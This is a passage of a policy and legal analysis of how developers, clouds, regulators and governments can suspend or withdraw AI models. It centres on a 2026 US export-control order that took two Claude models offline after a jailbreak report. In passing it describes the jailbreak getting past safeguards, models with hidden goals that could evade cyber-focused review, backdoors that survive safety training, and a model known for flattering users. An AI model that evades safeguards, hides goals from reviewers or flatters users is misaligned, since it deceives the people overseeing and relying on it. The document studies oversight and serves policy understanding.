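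LawAI suggests rewarding developers that report, perhaps by protecting them from sanctions as aviation regulators do. That would address the incentive problem more directly than another information-sharing forum. New York could also improve the reports without a new statute, because Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets the state's AI office add reporting requirements by rule, including information gathered after an incident. The office could require developers to name the model, its version and the kinds of product affected, so that a medical or banking regulator would know where to start looking.

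## The export-control order that took two Claude models offline in June 2026

None of the powers described so far would let a sector regulator take a model away from all its customers. In June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department, which controls exports, had that effect in a single evening. The department told the developer, Anthropic, not to give foreigners access to two new Claude models without a licence. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone.

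### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic considered the model's skill at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities too dangerous to offer to the public, so it gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners for defensive work. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards and was available to anyone. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026), customers could get it the same day from Anthropic, AWS and Microsoft's cloud.

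Within two days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past some of Fable 5's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

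Accounts of the next day differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat that it did not explain. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. (3 a.m. on Saturday in London).

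Lutnick's main requirement was that Anthropic get a licence to export the models to any destination or provide them to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to the letter quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened civil and criminal penalties for non-compliance but did not tell Anthropic to shut the models down. The requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It therefore could not keep serving Americans without also serving foreigners and breaking the order. Access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds stopped too, although the letter was addressed only to Anthropic.

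### Exports that never leave the country

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology and software as well as physical goods. BIS usually makes public rules for everyone, but it can also send one company a private "is informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The letter takes effect without public consultation. Commerce has often used such letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented, though not the use of such a letter.

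Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.

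The order applied inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". The regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a Californian chip company that gives controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa has made a deemed export to India. The rules do not count US citizens or permanent residents as foreign persons. The order also covered many of Anthropic's employees, because they are foreign persons under the rules.

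It is far from clear that using a hosted model counts as an export, because the weights stay on the server. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this a "release" of the model is a considerable stretch. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled person can sometimes work back from it to the source code. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on huge numbers of the original's answers. The essay answers that distillation resembles working back from object code, which the rule doesn't cover.

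BIS's own record also counts against the order. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend the controls to such use and would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, is more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he calls the legal framework at least plausible on its face. The weights are the clearest example of controlled technology, but a control on them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees and might lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Some of the model's answers might also count as technology if they contained information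 necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. That would support a ban on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop them.

The critics have the stronger argument, particularly because Commerce used a rule about military intelligence in a few countries to restrict users in every country. But courts take much longer to rule than a company takes to shut down a model. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company whose software developers include Canadians working from Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked the court to set the order aside and planned to seek an injunction. Commerce withdrew the controls a week after the suit. Anthropic, which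 was not a party to the case, had complied within hours of the order, so the order took effect despite its doubtful legal basis.

### The argument over the jailbreak

Freifeld, who saw a copy of the letter, reported for Reuters that its stated concern was an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would use or obtain the models. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on social media that a trusted partner had found a serious jailbreak, that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks called the export control a reluctant last resort.

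The government also reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, notes that the evidence was unclear and that Anthropic said the White House had not raised the suspicion with the company.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic found in later tests that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how to exploit one of them. Every model that Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic warned that if the government recalled every model with a jailbreak of this kind, no developer could release a new model.

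Anthropic had a large commercial interest in these findings, but some outside experts agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a security company, and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She said the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders of computer systems need AI to answer. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. The government has not published an evaluation that contradicts Anthropic's tests, so the public evidence suggests that this jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere.

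Officials also had a broader worry, regardless of how serious one jailbreak was, that Anthropic had described the underlying model as too dangerous for the public and then released it with safeguards it admitted were imperfect. In Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, the security researcher Peter Girnus argues that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

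Members of Congress objected mainly to the process. Two Democrats and two Republicans wrote to Lutnick on 18 June to ask what evidence and standards the department had used, whether other available models had the same abilities, and what would have to happen before it restored access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

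Some critics suspected that the order was politically motivated. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied that the dispute was connected to the export order. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that a federal judge struck down the label in August as a violation of Anthropic's constitutional rights. The ruling makes the critics' suspicion easier to understand, but it does not show why Commerce acted in June.

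The order alarmed foreign governments whose citizens had lost a service because of a decision in Washington. The UK's AI Security Institute, a leading tester of advanced models, was evaluating the two models when it lost access. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to infrastructure such as electricity, which can be shut off by whoever controls it.

Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

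### How the models came back

Commerce restored access in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the number of organisations at more than 100, including large companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June.

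| Dates in 2026 | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Older Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | A small number of partners | The public | Available |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers | Available |
| 26 to 30 June | More than 100 approved US organisations | No customers | Available |
| From 1 July | Restored to approved organisations | Returning to the public, first on Anthropic's own services | Available |

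*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the terms in Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and to report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

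The technical fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. Another developer would therefore have trouble working out how to get a similar order lifted.

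Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has tools to limit the spread of their models. An unnamed source told Axios that the order had in practice created a licensing system, because no company would want to defy the White House. Anthropic had a particular reason to avoid a long fight because it had recently filed to go public.

### Sector regulators and continuity

None of the main accounts of the episode describes a role for the FDA, NHTSA, the FCC or a banking regulator. Anthropic named the federal bodies it had worked with on AI security over the previous ten weeks: the White House's cyber and science offices, the Treasury, Commerce and the national security agencies. The Treasury comes closest to a sector regulator, because the OCC is part of it. But Bessent was involved largely because criminals or foreign governments might use Mythos to attack the financial system.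 He was not reviewing how banks used the model in their own work.

A more thorough export-control process would probably not have involved the sector regulators either. BIS shares ordinary licence applications with the State, Defense and Energy departments, none of which oversees hospitals or banks. The June letter did not require those departments' approval.

There is no public sign that anyone warned hospitals or banks before the models went offline. Anthropic had less than five hours between the letter and the shutdown, and it apologised to customers for the disruption. Al Carns, a British MP, said UK hospitals had been using Fable 5. It is unclear from Nolan's report of his remark whether they used it to treat patients or only for office work.

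The government also published no plan for keeping services running. Lutnick explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence but gave customers no time to switch. They had to make their own arrangements, which were easier because Anthropic's older models stayed available. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether any of their tools used the two models indirectly, for example through another supplier's software. It also warned that changing models might require new validation or a review under sector rules. The hospital and bank in the four-sector example might therefore need to do regulatory work before they could use a replacement, even though their regulators had no part in the order.

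The approved list of 26 June resembles the list of safety-critical customers that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, but it came two weeks after the shutdown instead of before it. Anthropic said the organisations on it operate and defend critical infrastructure. The hospital in the example would have benefited only if it had been on the list and could have used Mythos 5 instead of Fable 5.

Some regulators and advisers did respond later. *UK financial regulators' tone shifts on AI after frontier models access shock* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that British officials sharpened their warnings about AI after the order disrupted access. But when Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, sent Parliament a seven-page letter about advanced AI and cybersecurity on 9 July, he did not discuss the shutdown. He expected banks to prepare for attacks on their technology suppliers, which is a different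 problem from a working supplier having to switch off a model. Clearwater (2026), a healthcare security company, addressed the order more directly, telling its audience that it had implications for contracts, dependence on AI suppliers and continuity planning.

### How far the same power would reach

The June order showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from customers worldwide within hours, and that the US government can force it to. It was an easy test in one respect, because few organisations could have built essential services around Fable 5, which had reached a huge number of people but was only three days old.

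The legal grounds in the letter do not exclude older models, so Commerce could try to restrict a model that hospitals and banks had used for years in the same way. That would be harder to justify, because the regulations exempt some widely distributed software and foreign users would already have had years to learn from the model. An overnight shutdown would also do much more damage, which would put pressure on Commerce to allow exceptions or a period of notice.

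A suspicion of misalignment would fit the order's legal basis poorly. Commerce acted because foreigners might misuse the model. If the regulators in the four-sector example suspected a hidden goal, Commerce would have to connect the goal to foreign military intelligence or argue that national security justified interim controls. Bringing the model back online would also be harder. Anthropic knew which behaviour it had to block and could train a classifier to do it. If the concern were a hidden goal, nobody would know exactly what to block, and a filter would leave the goal in place.

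Export controls would not halt a model used only by US citizens and permanent residents, because serving them requires no export licence. The June shutdown therefore resulted partly from the limits of Anthropic's technology. Greenberg Traurig now advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on nationality. If developers adopt reliable controls, a similar order would cut off foreign persons while most American users kept access to the same model. It could still disrupt a US hospital, because a nurse on a work visa is a foreign person.

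Export controls would be hardest to apply to open-weight models. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, notes that export restrictions have so far not covered these models because nobody can contain them after publication. Commerce might still stop an American developer from publishing its next model, but it could do little about foreign developers. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests, and it stayed available throughout the shutdown.

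## Other powers that can reach the model itself

The Commerce Department can take a model away from several sectors at once. A developer can also do this, without any order, and a cloud company can do part of it. Some public bodies also have powers that do not depend on a product's intended use or a firm's licence. Legislators designed most of those powers for other problems, such as privacy breaches, misleading advertising and war, so they are not well suited to dealing with a suspicion that a model has hidden goals.

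### The developer

The developer of a hosted model can stop it within hours, as Anthropic did in June, and does not need evidence that would satisfy a court. Contracts seldom prevent this. For example, Anthropic's commercial terms let it suspend access if it sees a risk to its services or if the law prohibits it from providing them. Anthropic normally gives customers at least 60 days' notice of planned retirements.

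Commercial pressure is a bigger obstacle to withdrawing a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but restored it to paying subscribers within days after many users who had become attached to it complained. It did not retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026, although the model was already known for flattering its users. A developer that withdrew a model because it suspected a hidden goal would face similar complaints from hospitals and banks, and would have less evidence to justify the decision.

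Developers have also made public safety commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. Each company decides whether it has reached its own threshold, and some reserve the right to change their requirements. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

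The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control for advanced models: monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The companies should fix any problems these checks reveal. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, and its reported terms do not let anyone outside a company order it to withdraw a model.

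The accord at least mentions alignment, unlike most of the public powers below. But the people who would have to act on an auditor's warning have a great deal of money at stake. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of catastrophic risks from its technology. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would delay its share offering until it could make safety decisions with confidence.

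Some developers say that their own control is not enough. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that governments need the authority to keep a model off the market, or discourage its release, when there is a significant chance that it will cause a catastrophe. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, shortly before 2 December.

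### Cloud companies

A cloud company can stop a model by no longer offering it to customers or by ending the developer's server rental. The second is far more drastic, because it could also interrupt the developer's other models and research.

Cloud companies have cut off customers quickly before. In January 2021 AWS gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before ending its hosting over violent posts. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry, after a review supported press reports that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance. In both cases the company was enforcing its terms against a customer's conduct, not responding to a defect in a model it was selling.

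A single cloud company usually controls only part of a model's supply. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude, and Anthropic sells it directly, so an integrator that lost access through one could often buy it from another. In the four-sector example, the hospital's product might fail while the bank's kept working, only because their suppliers had chosen different clouds.

These companies also profit from the models as sellers and investors. Amazon apparently kept selling Fable 5 through AWS after its own researchers found the jailbreak, until the government acted.

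### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law across most of the American economy. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices, whatever the product. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices.

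In the four-sector example, the Act's exemptions leave the FTC with no authority over banks, most non-profit hospitals, or phone companies when they act as common carriers. But developers and integrators are usually ordinary companies, so the FTC may be able to act against a model's supplier even when it cannot act against the organisations using the model.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring a case before an administrative judge, which often takes more than a year, or ask a federal court for a temporary order, which can take days. Its settlements have also required companies to delete models. In 2021, Everalbum, a photo-storage company, had to delete the facial-recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent. In 2023, the FTC barred Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years after the chain's system had wrongly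 identified customers as likely shoplifters. Rite Aid also had to delete the models it had developed from customers' images.

The Rite Aid case is the more useful precedent, because it concerned harm from the system's mistakes as well as the way the company obtained its data. Still, both companies agreed to their orders, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could force deletion on an unwilling developer. Each company's system also did only one job. A court asked to order the deletion of a general-purpose model would have to weigh the model's benefits to millions of other users, and might prefer a narrower remedy.

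The FTC's best argument about a misaligned model might be that its developer deceived customers. If the developer told them that outside auditors had checked the model, but concealed the auditors' warnings, the FTC could challenge that statement without proving that the model had hidden goals. The accord adds to the promises that companies could break. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

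The FTC might not bring such a case. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake reviews, partly because the order burdened AI innovation. In June 2026 the Supreme Court backed President Trump's removal of an FTC commissioner, which makes it harder for the agency to pursue a developer against the White House's wishes.

### State attorneys general

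Every American state has a consumer-protection law, and its attorney general can usually ask a court for an injunction against a company that does business there. In January 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into xAI over Grok's fake intimate images. Two days later he sent the company a cease-and-desist letter that demanded an end to the illegal images but did not require xAI to withdraw the model. Bonta could address the developer directly, whereas Ofcom had to work out whether each version of Grok was a type of service that the Online Safety Act covered.

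The attorneys general of California and Delaware have additional power over OpenAI because a non-profit foundation controls the company. Before they let it restructure in October 2025, they obtained commitments that included a safety committee with authority to halt a model's release. The committee belongs to the foundation, so the attorneys general could try to enforce the commitment but could not make the committee's decisions.

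A state injunction may protect only that state's residents. A developer could respond by blocking users there, although changing the model for everybody might be cheaper. Attorneys general also need evidence that the developer broke state law, and proving it could take years if the developer fights the case. Still, their interest in AI is growing. WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight after the November 2026 elections and tells companies to assess their exposure in states with new attorneys general.

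### Data-protection authorities and the two Italian cases

Medical notes, payments, drivers' hours and customer chats all contain personal data, so data-protection law applies to all four products in the example. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a national authority can limit or ban a company's processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. The UK's regulator has a similar power. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary notice that could have led to Snap being barred from offering My AI, a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to British users. It closed the case in 2024 after Snap carried out a fuller risk assessment.

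Italy's authority, the Garante, went further against OpenAI. On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later, before any full investigation, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, with immediate effect. It said OpenAI had not properly informed people about the use of their data, lacked a legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, and did not check users' ages.

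OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, though some people got around the block with virtual private networks. In April the Garante set out what OpenAI had to do to restore the service. The company published more information about training, gave people a way to object to the use of their data, and added an age declaration. It restored ChatGPT on 28 April, about four weeks after blocking it.

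The Garante's order applied to OpenAI itself, which none of the medical, transport or banking powers would easily do. But it covered only one service's processing of Italians' data. OpenAI kept running its models elsewhere, and Microsoft's Bing search engine, whose chatbot also used GPT-4, reportedly stayed available in Italy. OpenAI could satisfy the Garante with notices and settings, without changing how the model behaved.

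The second case began in January 2025, when DeepSeek's chatbot became popular worldwide. The Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January, after the app had disappeared from Italian app stores, the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data, again with immediate effect.

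DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before the order. On the day of the order, AWS announced that its customers could run R1 on Amazon's servers. An Italian company could therefore use the same model without sending any data to DeepSeek. The Garante's concern about data going to China would not apply to that arrangement, but any fault in the model's behaviour would still be present.

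Data-protection authorities may be able to act against a model itself, as well as the services that use it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, said in December 2024 that an authority could order a developer to erase a model trained on unlawfully processed data. The authority would have to show that such a severe measure was proportionate, and none has yet ordered the erasure of a leading general-purpose model.

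It has also become harder for Italy to act alone. OpenAI had no EU headquarters in early 2023, so any national authority could take up the case. OpenAI has since made its Irish company responsible for European users' data, which puts the Irish authority in charge of most cases. Other authorities can still take urgent measures in their own countries for up to three months.

### Emergency and defence-production powers

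American presidents have broad emergency powers, but lawyers disagree about how far these would apply to an AI model. They apply most clearly to a foreign service. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a largely foreign threat block transactions in which foreign countries or nationals have an interest. In 2024, the Commerce Department used rules based on that Act to ban Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States. It could probably use the same rules to bar American companies from buying access to a hosted Chinese model.

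Using the Act against an American developer's service to American hospitals is much more doubtful, because the government would have to find a foreign interest in those transactions. The Act also exempts personal communications and "informational materials". In 2020 federal judges relied on these exemptions to block the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok, and a developer could argue that the exemptions cover a chatbot's answers. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that courts will not readily read large unstated powers into it.

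The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence and make companies give priority to defence contracts. President Biden used its information-gathering provisions in 2023 to make developers report on their largest training runs, a requirement that ended when Trump revoked the order that imposed it. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act to obtain Anthropic's models without the company's usual restrictions. In both cases the government was trying to get something from a developer, not to restrict a model. One could argue that the president's power to allocate computing facilities includes taking them away from a dangerous model, but no court has accepted that argument. Most of the Act also lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

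A third statute, section 706 of the Communications Act, lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or the threat of one. Some lawyers have argued that this gives the president an internet "kill switch". Applying it to a developer's data centre would require an even broader reading. A president who acted without any statute would face the Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure decision, which held that President Truman could not take over steel mills on his own authority, even during the Korean War.

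The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 fits the four-sector example well. It lets ministers make temporary regulations in an emergency, which can include a threat of serious damage to human welfare through disruption to health services, transport, communications or the supply of money. The threat must be serious and urgent, and existing law must be unable to deal with it. Regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. No government has used this power, and a foreign developer might ignore the regulations outside the UK.

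### Executive Order 14409 and the federal review

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the export-control order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the closest thing the United States has to a general review of advanced models. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to create the review in consultation with White House offices and the Commerce Department.

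Under the order, officials test a model's skill at cyberattack and defence against a classified benchmark. The NSA's director then decides whether the model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The order gives no specific role to the FDA, NHTSA, the FCC or the bank supervisors.

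The review is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on the review authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or reviewers have too little time to find the risks. It also describes an apparent shift in federal policy from AI safety, which includes alignment with human values, to security. This shift matters for the four regulators' suspicion because a model with a hidden goal could escape review altogether if it is poor at hacking.

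The order does not let anyone stop a model that is already in use. It also leaves agencies' existing legal powers unchanged, so the Commerce Department could still send its June letter. A developer could not sue the government for breaking the promise of a voluntary process, because the order says it creates no enforceable rights.

The White House finished the detailed framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) adds that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and several smaller companies attended a meeting about it on 4 August. The executive order requires the benchmark to be classified but does not require the government to keep the rest of the framework secret.

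Public information about its contents comes mostly from unnamed people at those meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that it defines neither term clearly. During the review, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit their own employees' access and log who used it. Various officials would carry out the review, with no single agency in charge, so a hospital regulator with a concern about a model would have no obvious office to contact.

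The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Its main evidence is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic. OpenAI released the model to a small group of partners instead of the public, and said the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Industry representatives were also unhappy. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that Paul Lekas, of a software trade group, warned against ad hoc, one-off licensing. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the system "almost vibes-based".

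The Center, a left-leaning think tank, is right about new releases. OpenAI changed its plans and waited for permission, much as a company would under a licensing law. But the pressure came mainly from the export-control order, and such pressure works best on a developer that has not yet launched its model. A developer has much more to lose by withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks already use, so an informal request might not persuade it to do so.

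Federal testers also have limited resources. Developers can submit models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but Third Way, a centre-left think tank, notes that they can withdraw at any time and that the testing centre's $15 million budget is too small for reliable, systematic assessment.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covered and who had access to it. No announcement of its publication followed in November or early December. The administration had meanwhile turned to other arrangements, including a task force that will consult AI companies, infrastructure providers and the public (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'*). *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they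 use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the task force was shaping the government's relationship with developers by late October. Neither the task force nor the September accord is known to include a power to halt a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, has proposed an emergency power with prompt court review, but Congress has not enacted one.

### The European Union and China

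The EU's AI Act specifically empowers the European Commission to require providers of general-purpose models to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on providers that refuse. It can act if a provider breaches the Act or if, after an evaluation, it has serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The power covers only the EU market, and evaluations take time. The Commission has not yet used the power to withdraw a major model.

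China's 2023 rules on generative AI let the authorities order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, so officials know about many models before a problem appears. But the rules cover services offered to the public in China and exempt generative AI that an organisation uses only internally, which could include a hospital's summariser or a bank's fraud screen.

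### How the powers compare

The table assumes a hosted model from an American developer.

| Who | Trigger | Speed | Reach | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own judgement | Hours | Every customer, with any cloud company's cooperation | It loses revenue and customers by acting |
| Cloud company | Breach of its terms, or its own judgement | Hours to days | Customers on its own cloud | Other clouds may still sell the model |
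| FTC | Unfair or deceptive practice | Days for a temporary court order, often years for a final one | The developer's US business | No precedent for a general-purpose model |
| State attorney general | Breach of state law | Days to years | Usually one state | The developer may only block or adjust the service there |
| Data-protection authority | Unlawful use of personal data | Days in urgent cases | Usually one country | The developer may fix the privacy problem and leave the model unchanged |
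| US president, under emergency laws | Foreign threat, defence need or war | Potentially days | Fairly clear for foreign services, disputed for American ones | Courts may reject a broad reading |
| Federal review under Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release | New closed models | Voluntary, with no power over models in use |
| European Commission | Breach of the AI Act or serious systemic risk | Probably months | The EU market | Little experience of enforcement |
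| Chinese authorities | Breach of rules on public AI services | Potentially days | Public services in China | Exempts internal use |

Only the developer can act both quickly and worldwide. The public bodies would mostly have to persuade or compel the developer to act, and most would first need evidence of something other than misalignment.

### Open weights and modified copies

None of these powers can fully recall an open-weight model. The FTC or the European Commission might order a developer to withdraw the official download, but copies already on other organisations' machines would keep working. Axios reports that the White House framework excludes open models and expressly avoids restricting them after release.

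Modified copies make the problem harder. DeepSeek's licence for R1 lets anyone change the model and share the result. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. DeepSeek had also published six smaller models, built on Alibaba's and Meta's open-weight models and trained on R1's answers. An order against "DeepSeek-R1" would have to specify whether it covered all of these.

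A regulator could not assume that retraining had removed the fault, because Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that hidden behaviour they had deliberately planted in language models could survive later safety training. It also could not assume that every descendant was dangerous, since a small model trained on R1's answers might not have picked up the same goal. Someone would have to test the copies separately, and many of them are on private machines.

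When an organisation runs its own copy of a model, sector suspensions may be the main tool left, because they act on that organisation. A bank supervisor can tell a bank to stop using a model on its own servers, even if the developer is in China or has gone out of business. Similarly, Australia did not need DeepSeek's cooperation in February 2025 when it ordered federal agencies to remove the company's products from government systems and devices.

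Such an order still depends on the deployer knowing which model it runs, which is harder if an integrator has renamed and retrained the model. A regulator could require suppliers to disclose which earlier models a model was built from, as some financial registers already do for subcontractors, and require the bank or hospital to confirm in writing that it has stopped using every version of the model. This would work reasonably well for organisations that want to keep their licences. It would not affect copies held by individuals and businesses that no sector regulator supervises.

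## Whether suspending a model in one sector moves the risk elsewhere

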